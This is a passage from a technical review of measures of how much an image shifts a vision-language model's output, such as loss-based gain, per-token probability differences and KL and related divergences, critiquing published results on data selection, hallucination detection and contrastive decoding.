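For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the threshold was −0.021. Words like "the" and "a", with a gain of 0.03, usually passed it, so the token step mostly removed tokens that the picture made *less* predictable and kept many that had nothing to do with the picture. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the threshold was 0.046, and training used only 12.14 million of the original 58.61 million answer tokens, compared with 38.45 million for the smaller model. This small change in the threshold has a large effect because a great many tokens have a gain close to zero.

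Both models improved on every benchmark that involves images, and their scores on four text-only benchmarks changed by less than half a point. For the smaller one, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.9% to 47.0%. When the researchers added misleading text to a question, its accuracy was 42.3%, up from 32.1%. A further experiment on this model separates the effects of the two selection steps:

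| Training data | MM-Vet (open-ended questions) | MMBench (multiple choice) | DocVQA (documents) | POPE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 28.6 | 65.5 | 22.3 | 87.1 |
| Random 70% | 27.3 | 56.0 | 21.4 | 86.6 |
| Top 70% by VIG | 32.3 | 57.6 | 22.1 | 86.5 |
| Top 70%, selected tokens only | 32.7 | 66.3 | 22.5 | 87.5 |

Lee and Hwang's main ablation does not support their claim that selecting examples by VIG was enough to outperform training on all the data on each of the four benchmarks. The clearest exception is MMBench, where selection alone scored almost 8 points lower. Selection did help a great deal on MM-Vet. On MMBench, the token step recovered the loss. The experiment did not include a version that dropped the same number of tokens at random, so it can't show how much of that recovery depends on VIG having picked the right tokens.

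### Help from the wrong picture

A positive gain doesn't always mean that the model used what the picture shows. In *Multimodal QUD*, Wu, Rudman and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a figure in a scientific paper might prompt. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the paper's title, abstract and figure caption, and measured its loss on such a question with and without the figure. They, too, call the difference in loss visual information gain.

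Wu and colleagues then replaced the figure with another one from the same paper. The wrong figure lowered the loss by an average of 0.38 compared with no figure, and raised it in only 11% of 38 cases. The right figure helped more, but some of the benefit evidently came from having any figure. Perhaps the model assigned a higher probability to a question about a figure when one was present. After they had trained the model on questions of this kind, the wrong figure raised the loss in 71% of cases, and the average change over all 38 was an increase of 0.15.

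Wu and colleagues also report a relative gain, which is the difference divided by the loss with the figure. They use it so that complex questions, which have a high loss anyway, don't automatically appear to depend more on the figure. The relative gain rose from 0.60 to 0.94 with training, and they conclude that the model relied more on the figure. The rise alone can't establish this, because the relative gain would also have risen if training had lowered the loss equally with and without the figure. The change in the effect of the wrong figure is better evidence because it compares two losses directly.

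### A falling loss that is mostly language

Loss-based gain can also show what a model learns from pictures during training. Some recent models have no pretrained image encoder and instead cut the picture into small square patches, whose pixels they feed to the language model through a single linear layer. Researchers have compared these encoder-free models with conventional ones by their loss on text that accompanies images, but a model can lower that loss just by getting better at predicting text.

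Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separate the two kinds of progress by scoring the same text three times: with the real image, with its patches in random order, and with a uniform grey image. The differences between the three losses are

$$\underbrace{L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{L_{\text{grey}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}_{\text{global information}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{real}}}_{\text{layout information}}$$

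Shuffling the patches preserves colours, textures and even the shapes of single letters, so global information is whatever the model gets from the patches regardless of their order. Layout information comes from their arrangement, and includes reading a word, which requires its letters in order.

The main example is an encoder-free model with 323 million parameters, tested on text about images of documents. Between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, its loss fell by 0.83 nats, from 2.35 to 1.52. At the end, global information was only 0.04 nats and layout information 0.06. Even if both had started at zero, the image would account for 0.10 of the 0.83 nats, so nearly all of the improvement was in predicting text.

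The same language model with a pretrained encoder called SigLIP 2 used the documents far more. These are the losses on document images after 40 billion tokens, in nats per token:

| | Grey image | Shuffled image | Real image | Global | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Pretrained encoder | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

Ge and colleagues also counted how often each model ranked the correct digit first when an answer contained a number from the document. With the encoder, accuracy was 62% for the grey image and 90% for the real one. Encoder-free models of four sizes gained only 2 to 3 points from the real image.

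Two models can have nearly the same loss and still use images differently. Ge and colleagues trained a smaller encoder-free model twice on the same number of tokens, once with batches four times as large. The final losses, averaged over six types of image, were 1.433 and 1.432 nats. On captions, however, layout information was 0.20 nats for the large-batch run and 0.27 for the other. The large-batch run was also worse at locating items in screenshots, getting 39.5% of the leading digits of coordinates correct, compared with 44.6% for the other run.

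Comparing the total gain of different models is riskier. On captions, the gain was 1.49 nats for the model with the encoder and 0.68 for the model without it, a difference of 0.81. With the real image, the two models' losses differed by only 0.49 nats. The other 0.32 arose because the model with the encoder predicted captions worse than the other model when the image was grey. Ge and colleagues advise against comparing total gains between models because a model that has learned to rely on images does badly without them.

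They consider layout information safer to compare. With shuffled images, the losses of the models with and without the encoder agreed to within 0.04 nats on five of the six image types, so the difference in layout information was almost equal to the difference in loss on real images. They also measured 19 publicly available model checkpoints. On document images, large encoder-free models such as Gemma 4 12B had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, close to the 0.65 to 0.82 of recent models with encoders. The public checkpoints use different tokens and learned from different text, so their losses on shuffled images are not comparable, and a model could score higher on layout partly because shuffling disrupts its predictions more.

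## Subtracting probabilities for a single word

The loss-based gain describes a whole answer. The simplest measure of the image's effect on a single word $w$ is the *probability difference*, $P(w) - Q(w)$, which lies between −1 and 1. In the blue-orange example, it is 0.85 for "blue", −0.85 for "orange" and 0 for "green". The differences add up to zero over the whole vocabulary, because any probability one word gains comes from the others.

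A positive difference means that the image made the word more likely, and a negative difference means that it made the word less likely. The sign doesn't show whether the word is correct. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, an image made a wrong word more likely. A photograph of an ordinary orange might also lower the probability of "orange" from 0.90 to 0.85, even though "orange" is the correct answer.

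### Five scales for the same change

The *log-probability difference*, $\ln P(w) - \ln Q(w)$, is the quantity that the KL divergence averages over the vocabulary and that the loss-based gain averages over an answer. A third measure subtracts logits. The *logit* of a probability is the logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The *logit difference* therefore measures how far the image shifts the odds of one word against all the others together. (Machine-learning researchers also use "logit" for the raw score that a model gives a token before softmax. Subtracting raw scores gives the log-probability difference plus a constant, which is the same for every token at one step but changes from step to step.)

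The last two measures divide the probability difference by something, either the sum of the two probabilities or the larger of them. Both results lie between −1 and 1. The table applies all five measures to three invented changes:

| Q → P | P − Q | Log-probability difference | Logit difference | Divided by the sum | Divided by the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
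| 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.94 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 → 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 4.71 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The probability difference is largest in the second row. The log-probability difference is largest in the first row, where the word became 100 times more likely. The logit difference is largest in the third row, because the total probability of all other words fell a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001.

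The two scaled differences rank words in the same order as the log-probability difference, since all three depend only on the ratio $r$ of P to Q. Dividing by the sum gives $(r-1)/(r+1)$, and dividing by the larger gives $1 - 1/r$ when the image raises the probability and $r - 1$ when it lowers it. Compared with the log-probability difference, scaling only compresses the large values. Dividing by the sum gives 1.00 for a word that becomes 10,000 times more likely and 0.82 for one that becomes 10 times more likely. No single word can therefore dominate the total when someone adds up or averages the scores of many words.

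The plain difference is the easiest to interpret. If the model picked words at random according to its probabilities, a difference of 0.45 would mean that the word appeared 45 more times in every 100 attempts. But the plain difference hides large relative changes in the probabilities of rare words. The log-probability difference shows these changes, although it depends heavily on very small values of Q. If Q is 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the log-probability difference rises by 2.3, while the plain difference hardly changes.

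### Earlier work on removing an input

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko compared three of these measures in 2008 as ways to explain a classifier's prediction for an individual case. They removed one input feature at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class. Their "difference of probabilities" is the plain difference, their "information difference" is the log-probability difference, and their "weight of evidence" is the logit difference.

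To remove a feature, they averaged the classifier's predictions over the values the feature could have taken. The equivalent for an image is M, the average prediction over possible images, not the output for a single black or noisy image. This average is easy to compute for a feature with a handful of possible values and much harder for an image.

Researchers first used subtraction on questions about pictures to choose better answers. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) worked with models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They wanted to remove what they considered bad language bias, such as the habit of calling all bananas yellow, but keep the useful part of the language prior, such as the link between a question beginning "what color" and answers that name a colour.

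Their system has three branches, which score each answer from the question alone, the image alone, and both together. In the more successful version, the system adds the three scores and converts the total into the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1. It then repeats the calculation with the question's score unchanged and the other two replaced by a constant that is the same for every answer. This second result represents the effect of the question alone. The system subtracts it from the first result and picks the answer with the largest difference, which may not be the most probable one.

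Niu and colleagues tested this on VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a model that relies on memorised answers does poorly. One of their base models had an accuracy of 37.1%. Training it with the extra branches, but answering from the combined branch alone, raised this to 48.3%, and the subtraction raised it to 55.1%. Most of the gain from subtraction came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%. Accuracy on questions about numbers rose by only half a percentage point.

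A benchmark with deliberately altered answer frequencies tends to favour any method that penalises the habitual answer. On VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark, the same system scored 60.9%, below the base model's 63.1%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the reference. On VQA-CP, it fell from 55.1% to 38.1% when Niu and colleagues replaced the single constant with values that followed the answer frequencies in the training data.

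### Three runs on a sign-language video

*Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in a more elaborate way, which a later paper on the KL divergence took as its point of contrast. It aims to detect hallucinations in sign language translation by measuring how much each word of a translation depends on the video. The model is translating the video, so a content word that it guesses from context is likely to be a mistranslation.

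The experiments used PHOENIX-2014T, a dataset of weather forecasts in German Sign Language, and CSL-Daily, a dataset in Chinese Sign Language. They tested two kinds of model, gloss-based and gloss-free. A *gloss* is a written label for a single sign. TwoStream-SLT, the gloss-based model, learned from videos with both glosses and translations. SpaMo, the gloss-free model, learned to go straight from video to text and relies on a language model to write the text.

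After a model has translated a video, it processes the same translation three times: with the true video, with no video (its attention to the video is switched off), and with a mismatched video taken from the same batch. For each word of the translation, this gives one with-video probability, P, and two reference probabilities. Most of the measures use only the larger of the two references:

$$Q_{\max}(w) = \max\{Q_{\text{none}}(w),\, Q_{\text{mismatched}}(w)\}$$

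The maximum is used because a word isn't grounded in the video if the model finds it nearly as likely with no video or with the wrong one. This strict test can penalise words that the model did read from the video. Suppose "rain" has a probability of 0.70 with the true forecast, 0.10 with no video and 0.50 with another forecast that also mentions rain. The log-probability difference is 1.95 against no video but only 0.34 against the maximum.

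Hamidullah and colleagues computed five measures from these probabilities:

- the log-probability difference between P and $Q_{\max}$;
- the logit difference between P and $Q_{\max}$;
- a "normalized probability gain", which works out as $P/(P + Q_{\max})$;
- the plain difference $P - Q_{\text{none}}$;
- the plain difference $P - Q_{\text{mismatched}}$.

They added two measures of what happens inside the model. The first is the angle between the model's internal states at that word with and without the video, divided by π so that it runs from 0 to 1. The second is the model's attention to the video minus its attention to a masked input. A weighted sum of all these signals, passed through a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, gives each word a *reliability* score. The sentence's score is usually based on the scores of the least reliable tenth of its words.

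The weights came from training on labelled sentences. To label the sentences, Hamidullah and colleagues adapted CHAIR, which measures the share of objects mentioned in an image caption that are absent from the image. Their version measures the share of content words in the translation that do not appear in a human reference translation. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it has at least one such word.

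This label is very strict. In one example from the German data, the reference is a warning that roads may become dangerously slippery ("gefährlich glatt"), and the gloss-based model's output was a warning of an increased risk of ice ("erhöhte glättegefahr"). Hamidullah and colleagues judged that translation adequate, but it would count as hallucinated because "glättegefahr" does not appear in the reference.

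### What the 97% means

In the main result, the reliability score detected hallucinated sentences with 97% accuracy. That figure is impressive only if a fair number of sentences were not hallucinated. Hamidullah and colleagues do not report the share of hallucinated sentences, but other results show that it was very high. In tests of video damage, about half of all generated content words were missing from the reference even with little or no damage, so few sentences can have had all their content words in the reference.

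The reported average precision allows a rough estimate of the share of sentences labelled hallucinated, because a score that ranks sentences at random has an average precision close to that share. On CSL-Daily, the gloss-based model's perplexity on its own translations ranked sentences only slightly better than chance, but its average precision was 0.98. This suggests that around 96% of the sentences were labelled hallucinated. The 97% comes from the gloss-free model on the same dataset. Hamidullah and colleagues describe that model as more prone to hallucinate, so labelling every sentence hallucinated would probably have been about as accurate.

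A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the share of sentences that are hallucinated. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated sentence gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sentence without hallucination, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The visual score in the table combines all the signals that compare the runs, while the text-only scores use only the run with the true video.

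| AUC | CSL-Daily, gloss-based | PHOENIX, gloss-based | CSL-Daily, gloss-free | PHOENIX, gloss-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (P of the chosen words) | 0.647 | 0.618 | 0.953 | 0.926 |
| Entropy of P | 0.729 | 0.639 | 0.958 | 0.871 |
| Visual score | 0.803 | 0.827 | 0.951 | 0.918 |
| Visual and text-only scores together | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

The visual score was much better than confidence for the gloss-based models, but confidence did as well or slightly better for the gloss-free ones. This fits poorly with the argument that gloss-free models most need a visual check because they ignore the video. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Hamidullah and colleagues report an AUC gain over entropy of 0.20, "consistent across all settings", but the gain in the table ranges from −0.01 to 0.19.

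The combined score had the highest AUC in all four cases, so the comparison with other videos does seem to add information beyond the model's own uncertainty. But on the gloss-based CSL-Daily translations it was only 75% accurate, compared with 96% for the visual score alone. We would expect a score to rank sentences better but classify them less accurately if accuracy depended mostly on labelling nearly all of them as hallucinated.

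The comparison may favor the visual score for two reasons. The score has learned weights for at least seven signals, while confidence is a single quantity. The score may also include confidence, P. Hamidullah and colleagues list P as an optional eighth signal, which their main formula includes and their step-by-step algorithm leaves out. In an appendix, they report that P is a very strong predictor when they add it, and that it reduces the weight on the other signals.

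### How much of the result is due to subtraction

Hamidullah and colleagues' nearest test of subtraction by itself is their analysis of the learned weights. The log-probability difference was by far the most important. The logit difference, the normalised gain and the attention signal had smaller positive weights, and the angle between internal states had a small negative one. The two plain differences added very little once the others were included.

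This is some evidence for preferring logarithms to plain subtraction, but subtraction may still be useful. All five probability measures come from the same few numbers, and when inputs overlap this much, a classifier can put nearly all the weight on one of them even if another would have done almost as well alone. Separate AUC figures for each measure would allow a direct comparison.

If reliability measures dependence on the video, it should fall when the video gets worse. Hamidullah and colleagues dropped between 1% and 40% of the frames from the German videos. The translations deteriorated, but reliability went from 0.37 to 0.44, 0.43, 0.34 and 0.39. When they added noise to the features the model extracts from the Chinese videos, reliability fell from 0.41 to 0.36 at the lowest level of noise and then stayed between 0.36 and 0.39, while the share of unsupported words kept rising, from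 0.57 to 0.66. These figures show at most a weak trend, although Hamidullah and colleagues describe the decline as consistent and attribute the fluctuations to having trained the score to rank sentences.

A low reliability score also doesn't distinguish an invented word from an ordinary grammatical one. In an example from the slides, the correct translation was "I think the same about you", and the model wrote "I am hoping you are the same". The words "I", "you" and "same" scored about 0.9, as they should. The two pieces of the hallucinated word, "hop" and "ing", scored 0.24 and 0.26, but "am" scored 0.21, "are" 0.22 and "the" 0.25. A sentence score that uses the lowest values may therefore reflect either kind of word.

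Word pieces could also explain some of the gap between the two kinds of model. Hamidullah and colleagues found that log-probability differences were generally lower in the gloss-free models, and concluded that these models use the video less. But the gloss-free models split words into pieces, while the gloss-based ones mostly produce whole words. Once a model has written "hop", the text makes "ing" likely with or without the video, so the difference for "ing" is small.

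Hamidullah and colleagues also offer a proof that gloss-free training increases hallucination by weakening the use of the video. The proof assumes that gloss-free training weakens the use of the video, that weak use raises the rate of hallucination, and that gloss-free training affects hallucination in no other way. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the proof assumes every claim that is in dispute.

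### Words that a noisy image makes more likely

A score published in 2026 gives more attention to negative differences. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, compare the model's probabilities for the real image and for a copy with so much noise that little of it remains visible. Their measure of visual dependence divides the difference by the larger probability:

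$$d(w) = \frac{P(w) - Q(w)}{\max\{P(w),\, Q(w)\}}$$

They call a token *image-positive* if $d$ is at least 0.25, *image-negative* if it is below −0.25, and *image-invariant* in between. The model gives an image-negative token a higher probability when it can barely see the image. When $d$ is 0.25, Q is three quarters of P. Since P can't exceed 1, a token with a Q above 0.75 can never be image-positive, even if the real image makes it certain. Many tokens in fluent text are that predictable, which partly explains why most tokens were image-invariant.

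Shen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs in detail and sorted the objects it named by whether they were in the photograph and by type of token. Image-invariant tokens contained most of both the real and the hallucinated objects. In one description the model named a "Nintendo Wii console", where only the first piece, "N", and the last word depended on the image, and the rest followed from the beginning of the name.

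They also found that about 95% of hallucinated objects were within three tokens of an image-invariant token, while only about half were that close to an image-positive one. They infer that these hallucinations come mainly from the language side of the model. But when most tokens are image-invariant, almost any word will have one within three tokens, so the 95% is weak evidence. It is more informative that most hallucinated objects were themselves image-invariant, although most real objects were too.

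Image-positive tokens included hallucinated objects as well as real ones, and image-negative tokens were mostly words that do not name objects. So the sign of $d$ did not separate real objects from hallucinated ones.

Shen and colleagues used $d$ to change how much a model learns from each token in training. One version gives more weight to image-positive tokens and the other to image-negative tokens, in both cases at the expense of the rest. The change is moderate. At their usual setting, the most image-negative token possible counts 1.65 times as much as an image-positive one. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object:

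| Model and number of training examples | Ordinary training | More weight on image-positive | More weight on image-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 | 57.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Bunny-1.1-8B, 71,000 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 40.4 |

More weight on image-negative tokens reduced hallucination in all five cases. By this measure, more weight on image-positive tokens increased hallucination in only two of the five, although Shen and colleagues write that it has this effect. In all five, it increased the share of real objects that the captions mentioned. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

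The model hallucinated less after learning more from words that the picture makes less likely, which seems odd. Shen and colleagues point out that these words rarely name objects, so giving them extra weight leaves less for the words that do. The model may have become less likely to name objects, and in four of the five cases it mentioned slightly fewer of the real ones. Training a version that takes weight away from object names directly, or from tokens at random, would show whether $d$ itself matters.

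They did include a random comparison when they used the score to filter training examples. They added up $d$ over each answer in the 150,000-example dataset, removed some of the examples, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the rest. When they trained on all the data, 57.0% of the model's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Removing a random tenth of the examples lowered this to 52.8%, removing the tenth with the lowest visual dependence lowered it to 49.2%, and removing the tenth with the highest lowered it to 44.4%. When they removed a fifth, the figures were 50.4% for random removal, 46.8% for the lowest visual dependence and 48.4% for the highest.

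So removing examples from either end was better than removing them at random, but a good part of the improvement came from having less data, regardless of which examples were removed. After the highest fifth was removed, the captions mentioned fewer of the objects that were really there (75.2%, down from 78.7%). Removing the lowest examples had almost no such effect. Lee and Hwang also saw fewer hallucinations after dropping the 30% of examples with the lowest loss-based gain.

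### A score for medical answers

Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, use subtraction while the model is answering, to correct the probabilities before it picks each token. Their Visual Grounding Score compares the original medical image with a noisy copy and divides the difference by the sum:

$$\text{VGS}(w) = \frac{P(w) - Q(w)}{P(w) + Q(w)}$$

This is the normalised gain from the sign-language study with a different reference input, multiplied by 2 and then reduced by 1 so that it ranges from −1 to 1.

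Kolli and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that the token is grounded in the image, a score near zero as typical of function words, and a negative score as a sign of possible hallucination. They assume that noise makes a grounded token less likely, whereas a hallucinated token comes from the language prior and so stays as likely as before or becomes more likely. Shen and colleagues' counts fit this poorly, since most hallucinated objects in their data had scores near zero and some had clearly positive ones. However, they studied long descriptions of everyday photographs, and short answers about X-rays may behave differently. Kolli and colleagues test their assumption only through its effect on accuracy, not by comparing the scores of correct and hallucinated tokens.

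The correction multiplies each token's probability by 1 plus the score, with a small minimum so that no token drops to zero, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At the default strength, the multiplier is

$$1 + \text{VGS}(w) = \frac{2P(w)}{P(w) + Q(w)}$$

Suppose the model's answer is uncertain, with probabilities of 0.55 for "orange", 0.40 for "blue" and 0.05 for "green", while Q is still 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The multipliers are 0.76, 1.78 and 1, and after rescaling "blue" leads with 0.60 and "orange" has 0.35. This corrects a mistake if the picture shows the blue orange, but replaces a right answer with a wrong one if it shows an ordinary orange in bluish light. The method will therefore help most when the language prior is often wrong and the model's leading answer is uncertain.

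The bounded score can at most double a word's probability before rescaling. Visual Contrastive Decoding, an earlier method, subtracts log probabilities, and at the setting Kolli and colleagues used, it multiplies each probability by P/Q, which has no upper limit. For a word whose probability rises from 0.0001 (Q) to 0.01 (P), the multiplier is 100, compared with 1.98 for the bounded score. The earlier method reduces this effect by discarding words that are too unlikely given the image, but the remaining words can still gain a lot when Q is very small.

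Kolli and colleagues tested both methods on three medical models and two benchmarks. The table gives the overall score, which combines accuracy on questions with fixed options and the share of the correct words that appear in open answers. Greedy decoding makes no correction. DoLA compares early and late layers of the model and never alters the image.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Visual Contrastive Decoding | DoLA | VGS |
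|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, VQA-RAD | 53.6 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| CheXagent, VQA-RAD | 49.2 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| MedGemma, VQA-RAD | 56.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 35.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 39.9 |
| CheXagent, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 43.2 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

The bounded score improved on greedy decoding in all six cases, while the log-based method did worse than greedy decoding in five. The improvements for CheXagent are very small, and the one on VQA-RAD is equivalent to about four of the 451 test questions. MedGemma improved the most, but on VQA-RAD DoLA gained 7.1 points without using a second image, compared with 8.2 for the bounded score. Much of the bounded score's gain there may therefore have little to do with whether the answers depend on the image.

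Kolli and colleagues also tried to test the score separately from the way they apply it. On VQA-RAD, LLaVA-Med improved by 0.7 points with what they describe as the score alone, without reweighting, and by 4.1 points with the full method. They do not explain how a score could change the answers without altering the probabilities, so the 0.7-point gain is hard to interpret. The comparison with Visual Contrastive Decoding is clearer because both methods contrast a real image with a noisy one. But the methods use different kinds of noise and different formulas, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage comes from the bounded scale.

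## KL divergence over the whole vocabulary

The measures above score one word at a time. The KL divergence instead averages the log-probability difference over all the words the model could produce at one step, weighting each word by its probability under P. For the blue orange, that average is 2.46 nats.

The divergence describes a step in the answer, so it would be 2.46 nats whichever of the three words the model wrote at that step.

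### Units and limits

With logarithms to base 2, the same divergence is 3.54 bits. In data compression, this is the average number of extra bits per word needed to store words drawn from P with a code designed for Q instead of the best code for P. The code designed for Q gives short codes to the words that are likely without the photograph.

The divergence is never negative, although single words can contribute negative amounts. The proof uses the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for any positive $x$. Substituting Q/P for $x$ and averaging under P gives

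$$-D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} \;\le\; \sum_{w}\big[Q(w) - P(w)\big] = 0$$

because both distributions add up to 1. The divergence is zero only if P and Q agree on every word.

A small divergence also limits how much any probability can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any word or group of words can have risen or fallen by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence in nats. If the divergence is 0.05 nats, the limit is about 0.16.

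KL divergence ranges from zero to infinity, and is infinite when Q gives zero probability to a word that P allows (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so in practice the divergence is finite but can be very large. If the text alone gave "blue" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, and "orange" the rest, the divergence would be 5.98 nats. Each further tenfold cut in the probability of "blue" would add about 2.07 nats, even though the model would almost never answer "blue" without the photograph in any of these cases.

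### Which distribution comes first

Swapping P and Q usually changes the result. The blue orange example is an exception, because P and Q contain the same probabilities with two of them exchanged. Suppose instead that, for a question about a traffic light, the model gives "red" and "green" a probability of 0.50 each from the text alone, and the photograph raises "red" to 0.999 and lowers "green" to 0.001. The divergence is 0.69 nats with P first and 2.76 nats with Q first.

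With P first, "green" has almost no weight in the average because the model now rarely picks it. The result cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even if the photograph rules out "green" completely. With Q first, "green" has half the weight, and the result grows without limit as the probability of "green" approaches zero. Putting P first therefore gives the highest scores to images that add a word the text had made improbable, and is less sensitive to images that rule out a word the text had made likely.

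Ye and colleagues put P first because they read the divergence as "Bayesian surprise", or how far new evidence moves someone from a prior to a posterior. Here Q is the language prior and the image is the evidence. Putting P first is also practical. A model that samples its answer draws each word from P, so the log-probability differences of the words it writes average out to the divergence with P first. Averaging to estimate the divergence with Q first would require sampling words from the run without the image.

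Despite these two reasons, this order isn't right for every purpose. Putting Q first might be better for checking whether the photograph ruled out a plausible wrong answer.

### Other measures of the whole distribution

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their equal mixture, so swapping P and Q doesn't change it. For the blue orange, it is 0.46 nats. It can't exceed ln 2, because the mixture always gives a word at least half the probability that P or Q gives it. If a fair coin toss decides whether the model receives the photograph or the stand-in, the divergence is also the mutual information between the toss and the next word, which is the average amount that the word reveals about the toss.

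Hoche and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to estimate which words of an answer depend on the image, as part of a measure of the model's uncertainty. They normalise the values across the answer, so each score measures only a word's importance relative to the others, not whether the answer as a whole used the image.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute probability differences:

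$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{w}\big|P(w) - Q(w)\big|$$

For the blue orange, total variation is (0.85 + 0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.85. The sum is halved because any probability that "blue" gains is probability that another word loses. Subtraction can therefore cover the whole vocabulary as well as single words, so comparing it with KL divergence can involve two choices, which words to count and whether to use logarithms. Gibbs and Su also describe total variation as the smallest possible chance that a word drawn from P differs from a word drawn from Q. In this example, even draws coordinated to agree as often as possible would differ 85% of the time.

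The *Hellinger distance* takes square roots before subtracting:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{w}\Big(\sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)}\Big)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance gives changes in small probabilities more weight than total variation does, and its maximum is 1. For the blue orange it is 0.73. Gibbs and Su leave out the factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$, which would make the blue orange's value 1.03. They also note that some authors use the name for the square of the distance. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

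The KL divergence, total variation and the squared Hellinger distance are all *f-divergences*. Each applies a function to every word's ratio P/Q and averages the results under Q. The function is $x \ln x$ for the KL divergence and $|x-1|/2$ for total variation, so the KL divergence's function grows faster when the image makes a word many times more likely.

The table compares the measures on four invented changes. The badly lit orange is the earlier example in which the model, given the photograph, assigned probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

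| Change from Q to P | KL, P first | KL, Q first | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue orange | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Blue orange, if Q gave "blue" only 0.001 | 5.98 | 2.79 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Badly lit orange | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Traffic light | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Lowering "blue" to 0.001 in Q more than doubles the KL divergence with P first, but raises the three bounded measures by only 6 to 20%. Which change is larger also depends on the measure. The badly lit orange scores higher than the traffic light by KL divergence with P first and by total variation, but lower by Hellinger distance and by KL divergence with Q first.

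### The image's influence along a caption

In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) compared whole distributions to find out how the image's influence changes as a model writes. Their *prompt dependency measure* is the distance between the next-token distributions with and without the image. The definition allows any distance, and they mainly used Hellinger distance. They applied the measure to captions that LLaVA wrote for photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

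The distance shrank as the captions got longer. An exponential fit gives a decay rate of 0.016 per token, so the distance halved about every 43 tokens. The models rarely named absent objects near the start of a caption but did so more often later. Favero and colleagues conclude that the model gradually loses the visual information, which they call "conditioning dilution".

The distance can shrink even if the model is still using the image, because the run without the image still receives the caption so far, which contains much of the same information. In one example from Favero and colleagues, the caption has already mentioned a man who is likely a chef, so "kitchen" is a probable word with or without the image. They accept that the decline is harmless if the caption already contains everything relevant. Mentions of absent objects may also increase because captions tend to name the most obvious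 objects first and leave the difficult ones for later.

They also point out that the Hellinger distance depends on many unlikely words, which have little effect on what the model writes. So they also took the most probable word with the image and looked up its rank without the image. A rank of 1 means that greedy decoding would choose the same word with or without the image. The average rank approached 1 after about 30 tokens.

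Favero and colleagues then tried to counteract the decline. Their decoding method, M3ID, adds a multiple of each word's log-probability difference to its log probability, unless the model is already confident about the next word. The multiple grows along the caption. At the setting they found best, it is about 0.8 at the 30th token and 6.4 at the 100th. If fading influence causes hallucinations, this should work better than a constant correction, especially in long captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object:

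| Model and type of caption | No correction | Constant correction | Growing correction (M3ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, short | 17.5 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA 7B, detailed | 35.6 | 33.7 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA 13B, short | 18.5 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA 13B, detailed | 31.8 | 28.7 | 27.5 |

The growing correction did clearly better than the constant one on the smaller model's detailed captions. On the larger model's, it was only 1.2 points better, not much more than the variation between runs. With the growing correction, the smaller model's detailed captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the image (67.4%, compared with 69.9% with the constant correction), which by itself would tend to reduce errors. The results give the fading explanation some support, but much of the benefit came from applying any correction at all.

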